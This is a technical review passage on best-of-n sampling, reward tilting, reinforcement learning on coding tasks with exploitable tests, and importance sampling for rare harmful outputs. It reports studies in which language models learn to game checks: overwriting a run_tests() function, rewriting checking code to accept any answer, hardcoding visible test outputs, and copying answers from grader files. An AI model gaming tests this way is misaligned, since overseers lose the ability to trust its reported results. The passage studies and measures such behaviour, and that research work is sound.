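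Best-of-n can still lose its gain in true reward when an independent error has a power-law tail. *Whether or Where?* (2026) calculates how quickly the true reward then returns to the base model's level as n grows. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. For large n, the remaining gain is about 2.66/√n, which is 0.027 at n = 10,000 and 0.0027 at n = 1,000,000. With heavier tails, the gain disappears faster.

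If the errors are normally distributed, quality keeps improving as n grows, but very slowly. When true rewards are spread evenly up to some maximum, the average shortfall from that maximum is approximately the error's standard deviation divided by √(2 log n). Halving the shortfall requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 to a trillion.

Whether best-of-n performance declines when the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail depends on which responses make up that tail. Yano and colleagues show that performance can keep improving if correct responses dominate the highest scores.

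### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n is a compromise between the two methods. It draws n responses and returns one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β r). With n = 1 it samples from the base model, and at very large β it becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with β fixed, it approaches the tilted model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence of the tilted model from soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that this rate can't be improved in general. In the paper's example, the reward from ordinary best-of-n was clearly below the maximum possible at its KL divergence until n reached about 50, whereas soft best-of-n could stay close to that maximum for all n.

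Soft best-of-n is also subject to the factor-n limit, because it can return only a response that it has drawn. The tilt makes rewards above five standard deviations 23,000 times more likely, so soft best-of-n would need at least 23,000 draws to match it. In the three-response example at β = 4, the tilted model produces nonsense 96% of the time, but soft best-of-64 does so at most 6.2% of the time. A small n is therefore a safeguard that β alone doesn't provide. Soft best-of-n approximates the tilted model least accurately for rare outputs with very high scores, which a developer may prefer if they are worried about reward errors.

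### Best-of-Tails

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues mentioned earlier, adjusts the strength of selection for each prompt. It works as follows:

1. Draw n responses and scale their rewards to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the K highest rewards, with K about √n, and calculate how far each is below 1. Divide the same gap for the next-highest response by each of these gaps, and average the logarithms of the ratios. This average, called the Hill estimate, is κ.
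3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts.
4. Return one response at random, with weights [1 + (α − 1) r/λ]^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, the weights approach exp(r/λ), as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2 they are linear, 1 + r/λ.

The estimate κ describes how many responses score close to the maximum. The share of responses within u of the maximum is modeled as u^(1/κ), so 40% are within 0.01 when κ = 5, but only 3% are within 0.5 when κ = 0.2. When many responses have nearly perfect scores, choosing aggressively among them adds little proxy reward and risks selecting for errors, so the method moves toward linear weights. When high scores are rare, linear weights would barely favor the high-scoring responses, so the method moves toward exponential weights.

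Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with three language models and four reward models on grade-school math, competition math and college-level multiple-choice questions. With Mistral-7B and a reward model based on Gemma, it outperformed all the fixed methods on competition math. With a Llama language model and a Llama reward model, it matched ordinary best-of-n on the multiple-choice questions. With Gemma models on grade-school math, it behaved like the linear method. So its main benefit is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance which fixed method suits a task.

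The estimate is noisy because it uses only the top √n scores. Its standard error is roughly 35% at n = 64 and 18% at n = 1,024, and Hsu and colleagues warn about high variance below 50 draws. They describe their formula for α as a heuristic and note that reward distributions with several peaks can distort the estimate.

At λ = 0.01, a value used in one test, the interpolation also gives most prompts something very close to linear selection. A prompt with the median estimate gets α = 1.5, which seems halfway between linear and exponential weights, but a reward of 1 then gets only 1.23 times the weight of a reward of 0.9. The ratio is 1.11 for linear weights and about 22,000 for exponential ones. Even a prompt whose estimate is a tenth of the median gets a ratio of only 2.8.

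A more basic problem is that Best-of-Tails uses only proxy scores, which don't measure whether the highest-scoring responses are good. If high scores are rare because only an unusual error produces them, the method selects more strongly for responses with that error. Yano and colleagues' result points to the same weakness, since two prompts can have identical reward distributions even though the top-scoring answers are mostly correct for one and mostly wrong for the other.

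### Tempered tilting

All these methods start from the base model's own probabilities. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, change that starting point by raising the probabilities to a power:

π(y) proportional to π0(y)^α × exp(β r(y))

Here α is an exponent on the base probability, unrelated to the α of Best-of-Tails. The ordinary tilt has α = 1. A larger α favors responses that were already likely, α = 0 removes the effect of the base probabilities, and a negative α favors unlikely responses even without a reward.

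In the three-response example at β = 4, raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of nonsense from 96% to 11%. With no reward, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of nonsense from 0.1% to 2.4%. Unlike in the ordinary tilt, a response's rarity directly affects its amplification factor when α is not 1. But the power applies to each response separately, so a bad behavior with thousands of very unlikely wordings loses much more probability at α = 2 than an equally common behavior with one standard wording.

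To approximate this distribution, Wang and colleagues use soft best-of-n with (α − 1) log π0(y) added to the score, so the factor-n limit still applies. They also combine several models and fit the weight of each on 200 labeled questions. On grade-school math, a small Gemma model averaged 43.7% accuracy by itself and 60.1% with the combined scores, while the strongest best-of-n baseline reached 59.4%. Most of the weight went to Phi-3.5, a much stronger model. When Phi-3.5 wrote the responses, its accuracy rose only from 81.5% to 83.9%, below the 84.5% of the strongest best-of-n baseline.

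## Reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests

A developer can use samples from the base model to work out what the tilt and best-of-n do, but has to train a model to see what reinforcement learning does. Coding tasks suit this comparison because a program can check both whether a response earned the reward and whether its code works.

Several recent experiments use an environment from *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025). A model attempts medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but a flaw lets the model's code replace that function with its own. A response earns 3 points if it passes either the real tests or the model's version, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, so a successful hack earns as much as a correct solution. Before training, Qwen3-4B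 hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. After about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time on new problems.

### Training as a growing tilt

An idealized training step maximizes the average reward minus (1/η) times the KL divergence from the current model, where η is the step size. This is the same objective that leads to the tilted model, with the current model in place of the base model. The solution is therefore

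π_(t+1)(y) proportional to π_t(y) × exp(η r(y))

Researchers call this update mirror descent. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) subtracts a baseline from the reward, which doesn't change the result. According to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), a standard algorithm called natural policy gradient makes the same update if the model has a separate parameter for every possible output.

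The exponents add up over T steps, so the result is the base model tilted with β = ηT. Without a fixed penalty for diverging from the base model, the tilt strength β grows for as long as training continues.

A fixed penalty eventually stops this growth. If each step also subtracts (1/β) times the KL divergence from the base model, one step changes the tilt strength from b to (b + η) / (1 + η/β). Over repeated steps, the tilt strength approaches β. But a weak penalty may have little effect in a short run. With β = 1,000 and η = 0.1, the tilt strength after 200 steps is 19.8, compared with 20 without the penalty.

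Under the growing tilt, the odds of a hack relative to a failed response rise by the same factor at every step. Suppose a model never solves the problem, and its hack rate is 0.09% at the start and 50% at step 100. The predicted rate is then 1% at step 34, 10% at step 69 and 90% at step 131.

Hacks should stay rare on problems that the base model solves much more often than it hacks, because the tilt preserves the ratio between correct solutions and equally rewarded hacks. If the base model solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks 0.09% of the time, hacks never exceed 0.45% of outputs. If it hacks at the same rate but solves the problem only 0.01% of the time, hacks approach 90%.

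When a detector misses some hacks, their average reward determines whether they become more common. Wong and colleagues subtracted 3 points whenever a detector with 90% accuracy flagged a hack. Hacks then averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, still more than the 0.5 points for an ordinary wrong answer. In one run, hacks came to dominate despite the penalty, as expected from the growing tilt. A 4-point penalty would have lowered the average to −0.1.

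GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses to a problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes this for rewards of 1 for success, which includes hacks that earn the reward, and 0 for failure. If a fraction p of responses succeed, the normalized rewards of successes and failures differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 32 at p = 0.1% and 2 at p = 50%. GRPO therefore takes larger steps when success is rare.

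With exact averages and small steps, a hack that starts with a probability of one in a million would take only 4% longer to reach 50% than one that starts at one in a thousand if rewards are normalized, and twice as long if they are not. Real groups are small, however. In a group of 16, a single success gets a normalized reward of at most 3.9, so very rare hacks still take longer to grow.

### Exploits that training never samples

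The ideal update raises the probability of a hack, however rare the hack is. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the exact update never reduces a positive probability to zero in a finite number of steps. But real training can directly reinforce only the hacks it samples. As with best-of-n, a hack of probability p appears at least once in N responses with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

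Wong and colleagues sampled 256 responses per step for 200 steps, or 51,200 in total. The table shows the chance of finding at least one hack in one step, in the whole run, and in a run with four times as many responses, assuming p stays constant.

| Probability of the hack | 256 responses | 51,200 responses | 204,800 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
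| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 40% | 87% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 5% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0003% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The hack in the LeetCode environment was almost certain to appear within the first few dozen steps. A hack a thousand times rarer would probably never have appeared. Rarity therefore does much more to keep a hack from becoming common under sampled training than under the exact tilt. But a developer who wants to rely on this has to estimate very small probabilities, for instance by importance sampling.

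Sampling settings can make a model even less likely to discover an exploit. In the *SimHack* training runs by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), the model chose each token only from the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. An exploit that required a token outside this set could not appear until training had made that token likely enough to be included.

A hack's probability can rise before training reinforces it. Wong and colleagues used a perfect detector to remove every successful hack from the training updates, but the hacking rate still rose to 0.9%. The detector left in responses that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, and these became more common. The fixed-p calculation therefore underestimates the risk when rewarded responses resemble the hack.

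Sampling also limits training's ability to find good solutions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Sampling found correct answers to some questions only before training and to others only after, and the first group was larger. The shortage of new answers fits the discovery calculation, but the losses do not fit the exact tilt, under which a response with the highest possible reward can never become less likely as β grows.

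### Countdown-Code: exploits learned before reinforcement learning

If discovery matters this much, a few examples of an exploit in earlier training data could have a large effect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a numbers game in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the code that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both.

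The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checking code accepts the answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. A hack has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The researchers used the proxy reward and a basic formatting reward for training, and the true reward only for measurement.

They first collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini for supervised fine-tuning, and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

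The researchers then trained eight Qwen and Llama models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Without the fine-tuning stage, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack during reinforcement learning, while the other six got better at the game.

Fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions before reinforcement learning led some of the six models to hack. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but their hack rates peaked at 80 to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

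When the researchers removed every hack from the fine-tuning data and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. This is strong evidence that the few hacks in the original data caused the later hacking in that model.

The growing tilt and the discovery calculation explain why so few examples could matter. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a hack from one in a million to one in a hundred, the hack will appear almost immediately, and it will need only a third as much tilt as before to reach a probability of one half.

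Another experiment varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. In all three models, the sharp rise in hacking came later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%, as the growing tilt predicts. Llama-3.2-3B leveled off at about 80% hacking regardless of the share. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With higher shares, both reached between 45% and 52%. These different final levels are compatible with the tilt, because it preserves the starting ratio of hacks to correct solutions.

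The type of hack also depended on the starting model. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checking code to accept any answer, as the o4-mini examples did. Qwen2.5-3B, without fine-tuning, usually changed the target to a number it could reach. Both hacks earned the same reward, so under the tilt, whichever was more common in the starting model should dominate.

The resistance of Llama-3.1-8B is harder to explain. Its hacks may have been too rare to find even after fine-tuning, but a starting rate of "nearly zero" is too vague to test this. Results for Qwen models also vary between environments. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless they were prompted to look for hacks.

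### How hacking spreads between problems

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B solved fewer Countdown-Code problems as their hacking increased, which Khalifa and colleagues describe as replacing correct solutions with hacks. The tilt should not have made correct solutions rarer, because they earned the highest possible reward.

The LeetCode results also conflict with the tilt in how often correct solutions replaced the test function. Hacks made up 79% of responses, and another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the function. At most 7% could have been correct solutions that left it alone, so at least two-thirds of the correct solutions contained an unnecessary replacement. The base model solved about 12% of the test problems and replaced the function in at most 0.09% of its responses. Since an unnecessary replacement earned no extra reward, the tilt would have kept it in fewer than 1% of correct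 solutions.

A likely reason is that the tilt treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A fake test function works on every problem, so reinforcing it on one can make it more likely on all the others, whereas a correct algorithm may help with only a few. The model may also be unable to determine whether its solution is correct when it writes the test function, and a fake test would earn the reward even if the solution is wrong. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

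Hacking also generalizes to tasks outside the training set. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks.

| Model | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B's hack rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to tamper with the checking code, but on HumanEval they typically wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into their solutions. An AI judge identified the hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain. The tilt formula doesn't predict any change on prompts that training never used.

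How far hacking spreads also depends on the model. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, EleutherAI found that a tendency to hack carried over to new coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

### SimHack: predicting when hacks take over

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that models both the random discovery of hacks and their spread between problems. It predicts the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first training step where at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. Their data came from 325 training runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, with more than 19 million responses. Most runs used the LeetCode environment described above.

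For each training problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. It works as follows:

1. Sample the untrained model many times on each problem to estimate the starting probabilities.
2. Choose the problems for the next step according to the planned training schedule, and draw random outcomes from their current probabilities.
3. Give each outcome a reward relative to the others for the same problem, as in GRPO.
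4. Update the log-odds of correct solutions and hacks on all problems, using effects learned from real training runs.
5. Repeat until the end of the simulated run, and simulate many runs to get a distribution of onset times.

The growing tilt would raise both log-odds by the same amount at each step. SimHack instead learns how much an outcome on one problem changes each behavior on every other problem.

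The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training setups. They compared its accuracy with that of a simpler method, which used the median onset of five real runs of each setup to predict other runs.

| Prediction method | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across setups |
|---|---|---|
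| Five real runs of the same setup | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The large error from real runs shows how much onset varies by chance. In one of the eight setups, both methods had zero error, probably because hacking never reached 50% and the researchers counted the last step as the onset. Without that setup, the errors are 26.9% and 12.9%, so the advantage remains. But eight setups is a small sample for a rank correlation, and all of them used the same pool of problems.

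SimHack also needs a lot of information about the hack in advance. To estimate the starting probabilities, the researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about 20 times the total that a 200-step training run generates. The reference runs must contain the same loophole. SimHack therefore can't be used to discover loopholes, though it can help a developer choose how to train around one they already know about.

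The tilt formula alone does not explain several of the findings. For example, a model with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach onset. The same average rate can come from many hacks on a few problems or a few hacks on each of many problems, and hacking could spread differently in the two cases.

Sampling more responses per problem also made hacking start earlier, although the exact tilt doesn't depend on the number of samples. Sampling explains this result well, because increasing the group from 16 to 64 responses makes a rare hack nearly four times as likely to appear in the group and raises the normalized reward of a lone success from 3.9 to 7.9.

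The order of problems also affected when hacking took over. When training began with the easy problems, hacking took over earlier than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that the later, harder problems then offered few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. They used SimHack to choose four better orderings and tested them in real training. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems before onset.

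### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Experiments that train small models on a known loophole can't show how often large models take shortcuts in ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, in which they could take shortcuts like copying answers from the grader's files or inventing results for a step they had skipped.

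The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, V3 was trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four task families.

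The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' entire post-training differed. V3's fine-tuning might have suppressed exploits that were already common in the pretrained model, or R1-Zero might have been more persistent in searching for shortcuts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also used more exploits than related models, but those comparisons have similar confounders.

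R1-Zero's rate is 23 times V3's, but this ratio is not an amplification factor. Calculating one would require the rate of the pretrained model, which Thaman did not test. The tilt formula can't predict the result either, because R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used different tasks and the formula has no term for transfer between tasks.

### What a stronger KL penalty does

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty prevents hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 (β = 20) and tested it under four system prompts, including one with an instruction not to hack. They also tried an alternative penalty that applied only to the model's responses without a system prompt, while training on the task used one. Accuracy in the table is averaged over the four prompts.

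| Training | Responses that hack | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO | 42–55% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with the ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| GRPO with the alternative penalty | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated hacking but also more than four-fifths of the accuracy gain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it worked largely by preventing useful change. The accuracy figures are noisy because they come from only three training runs per method and 150 test problems, but the same penalty coefficient also left little improvement in the earlier experiment on checkable prompt constraints.

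The exact tilt doesn't predict this result. Under Mroueh's formula for GRPO with a fixed penalty, β = 20 multiplies the odds of earning the reward by at least e⁴⁰, so the ideal model would almost always produce a correct solution or a hack, even on very hard problems. Raising the hack rate from 0.09% to 50% takes only 2.8 nats of KL divergence. At this coefficient, that adds a penalty of 0.14, while the normalized reward would rise by about 1 or more. The trained model must have stayed far from the optimum of its training objective. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts much like stopping training early.

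The alternative penalty nearly eliminated hacking under all four prompts, including the one used in training, and even a coefficient of 0.01 kept hacking at or below 0.7%. This result is even harder to reconcile with the formula. If each prompt had its own independent distribution, penalizing responses without a system prompt would not affect responses with one.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports a similar effect from penalizing only changes in how the model predicts the prompt's tokens. Across three tasks, this penalty kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. The tilt formula again predicts no effect, because the penalty doesn't change the reward or directly constrain the distribution over responses. These penalties can work only through the parameters that the model shares between different texts,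 so the KL divergence of the responses alone doesn't determine whether training will find and amplify a hack.

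## Estimating rare-output probabilities by importance sampling

Whether reinforcement learning discovers an exploit depends largely on how likely the model is to produce it when training starts. To predict whether an exploit will be discovered, a developer has to measure very small probabilities.

The direct method draws n responses and estimates the probability p of a set of outputs E as the fraction of responses that fall in E. When p is small, the relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(np). After 1/p draws, there is still about a 37% chance that no response has fallen in E. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p draws, which is 100 million responses for a one-in-a-million output. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that as p shrinks, the direct estimate stays accurate relative to p only if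 np grows without limit.

### Weighting the samples

Importance sampling draws from a different model, called the proposal, that produces E more often. It then weights each sample to correct for the difference. Let π be the target model, whose rare outputs we want to measure, and μ the proposal. The weight of a response is w(y) = π(y) / μ(y), and the estimate is

estimate of p = (1/n) × (sum of w(y) over the samples that fall in E)

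This is correct on average, because the proposal produces y with probability μ(y), and μ(y) × w(y) = π(y). The only requirement is that the proposal can produce every output in E that the target can. The variance is

variance = (1/n) × ( Σ π(y)² / μ(y) − p² )

with the sum running over E. It is large if the proposal rarely produces some output that accounts for much of p. The best possible proposal is the target model restricted to E. Every weight then equals p and the variance is zero, but calculating these weights requires knowing p in the first place.

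If a model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000, 500 direct samples have a 95% chance of containing none. If a proposal distribution instead gives harmful answers half the time, in the same relative proportions as the model, each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0002, and 500 samples estimate the probability with a standard error of 4.5% of its true value. Direct sampling would need five million samples to reach the same precision.

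A less suitable proposal can fail badly, even if it produces just as many harmful answers. Suppose a tenth of the target's harmful answers are blunt and the rest are hedged, while most of the proposal's are blunt.

| Harmful answers | Target | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.001% | 50% | 0.00002 |
| Hedged | 0.009% | 0.01% | 0.9 |

In 95% of runs with 500 samples, no hedged answer appears. The estimate is then close to 0.001%, a tenth of the true value, and the standard error calculated from the observed weights is only 4.5%. In most of the other runs, a single hedged answer raises the estimate to about 0.18%, 18 times the true value. The average over all runs is correct, but the true standard error is about 400%.

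### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that importance sampling needs roughly exp(L) samples, where L is KL(π ‖ μ), the KL divergence of the target π from the proposal μ.

L is the average of log w(y) under the target. If log w(y) is usually close to L, a typical target output is about e^L times as likely under the target as under the proposal. Together, the typical target outputs have probability near one under the target and so about e^(−L) under the proposal. It therefore takes about e^L draws from the proposal to see one of them.

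The theorem gives a threshold for the logarithm of the number of samples, n. If log w(y) typically varies by s around L, then n is large enough when log n is a few multiples of s above L, and too small when log n is a few multiples of s below L. Below the threshold, even the estimated total probability of all outputs, which should be 1, is usually too low.

For a rare set E, the relevant divergence is that of the target restricted to E from the proposal. If the proposal is the target, this divergence is log(1/p), where p is the target's probability of E, which corresponds to the 1/p draws needed for direct sampling. In the example, the divergence is log 2 for the good proposal and 8.0 nats, or about 3,100 samples, for the blunt one.

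Under a more exact condition from Beh and colleagues, the number of samples must be large compared with w(y)/p for the outputs that the target typically produces within E. For hedged answers this ratio is 9,000, so even 3,100 samples would be too few. The KL divergence gives a lower figure because it averages over both kinds of answer, whose weights are very different.

Beh and colleagues also prove that a proposal within D nats of the restricted target must produce E with probability at least e^(−D). The converse is false, since the blunt proposal produces E half the time without being close to the restricted target. A high rate of harmful samples is therefore not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

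The variance formula gives a much larger sample size, because the variance of the weights is the chi-squared divergence. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both the KL and chi-squared divergences. For a tilt of normally distributed rewards, keeping the variance small takes about exp(2L) samples, the square of the exp(L) given by the KL divergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this is often many more samples than necessary.

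### Predicting a tilted model from base-model samples

In principle, importance sampling lets a developer predict the effect of optimization without training anything. The developer samples responses from the base model, gives each a reward score r, and weights it by exp(β r). The developer then divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which replaces the unknown normalizer. The developer can reuse the same samples for any β.

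However, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the KL divergence, from about 20 at 3 nats to 3,000 at 8 nats and nine million at 16 nats. In the 200-token example, the divergence is 22 nats, so importance sampling requires 3.6 billion samples, as many as best-of-n needed to match the tilt. Both methods need the base model to produce the tilted model's typical responses by chance.

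The three-response example shows how misleading a smaller sample can be. At β = 4, the tilted model produces confident nonsense 96% of the time, and the KL divergence of 6.55 nats implies that about 700 samples are needed. A sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no nonsense. In that case, the weighted estimate of the tilted model's share of helpful answers is about 86%, with a standard error of about two percentage points, when the true share is 3%. The estimated share of nonsense is zero. If one sample is nonsense, its weight of e¹² raises that estimate to 98%.

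With normally distributed rewards, the prediction fails more gradually. No weighting of the samples can reproduce the tilted model's average reward once that average exceeds the highest sampled reward, as it usually does at 16 nats with 10,000 samples.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the variance estimated from the samples is an unreliable way to detect a poor estimate. However different the two distributions are, this variance will probably have fallen below any given tolerance by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over repeated runs, and accepting the estimate only if this average is small, for instance below 1%.

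That check catches many failures, but Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample in which one output has half of the target's probability and the proposal almost never produces it. The three-response example has the same structure. In the 37% of 1,000-sample runs that contain no nonsense, the largest weight is only 0.9% of the total. Repeating the run would soon reveal the problem here, but not if nonsense were a thousand times rarer and its reward higher.

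### Rare behavior over random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced a benchmark for estimating how often a random input makes a particular token a model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured using 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

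Their two importance-sampling methods shift the input distribution toward inputs that give the chosen token a high score. Another approach, which they call activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching for high-scoring ones. Its best version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations on each of n inputs into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, which gives n² artificial examples to count.

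Importance sampling was more accurate than the other approach, and both did better than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs that produce the rare output. For example, if a program outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

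A later test on the same benchmark was less favorable to importance sampling. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. With a scoring rule that can handle zeros, they found that the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

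Their own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. A one-in-a-million event can become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the samples closest to the event, copies them, and varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the level already reached. With 1,000 independent samples per step, or 6,000 in total, the relative standard error would be about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 19 million samples to match that. In practice the copies are not fully independent, so the error is larger.

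Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to a distribution fitted to the model's activations. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD for the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The fitted distribution did not match the real activations far from the average, which caused some of their method's worst underestimates.

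In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting on models whose internals they can't see. They use a separate, open model to convert random numbers into prompts, which gives them an explicit probability distribution over prompts that they can use to test any model. They measure how severe each response is and gradually move the random numbers toward values that produce more severe responses. If two steps each keep the top 10% of samples, and 30% of the final samples pass the severity threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

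Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for extremely long and extremely repetitive responses, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long ones only. Using splitting, they found such behavior in every model and estimated its probability with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the model that generated the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the estimates don't measure how often the behavior occurs in real use. Length and repetition suit splitting because they increase gradually. Splitting would be much less useful for an exploit that gives no partial signs before it succeeds.

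### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

The probability of a harmful answer to a particular prompt is closer to what the tilt formula describes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured this probability directly. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

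| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Their importance-sampling proposal is a version of the target model altered to give harmful answers more often but otherwise stay close to it. From a family of such versions, they pick the one with the smallest estimated KL divergence of the target's harmful answers from the proposal. This divergence also determines the required sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem.

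With this proposal distribution, they estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. To validate the method, they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with those from 10,000 direct samples. Most pairs agreed closely, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It also worked for estimating how often models produced sycophancy and invented facts on small sets of ordinary but leading questions, and its advantage was largest where the behavior was rarest.

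The validation is weakest for the smallest probabilities. If the true probability is one in 10,000, 10,000 direct samples contain no harmful answer 37% of the time, and the comparison excluded such cases. The remaining direct estimates are about 1.6 times too high on average. For one request, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² with Phi-4, which is too small to check by direct sampling.

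The estimates also depend on the judge's accuracy. If the true probability of a harmful answer were one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless answers, false alarms would outnumber harmful answers by about ten to one, and drawing more samples would not correct this error.

Small changes in wording often changed the estimates more than sampling error did. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, and some raised the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. The request with an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² had a rewording with an estimate of 0.15%. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. In 100 samples per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer for 11% of 100 original requests and 61% of their worst rewordings.

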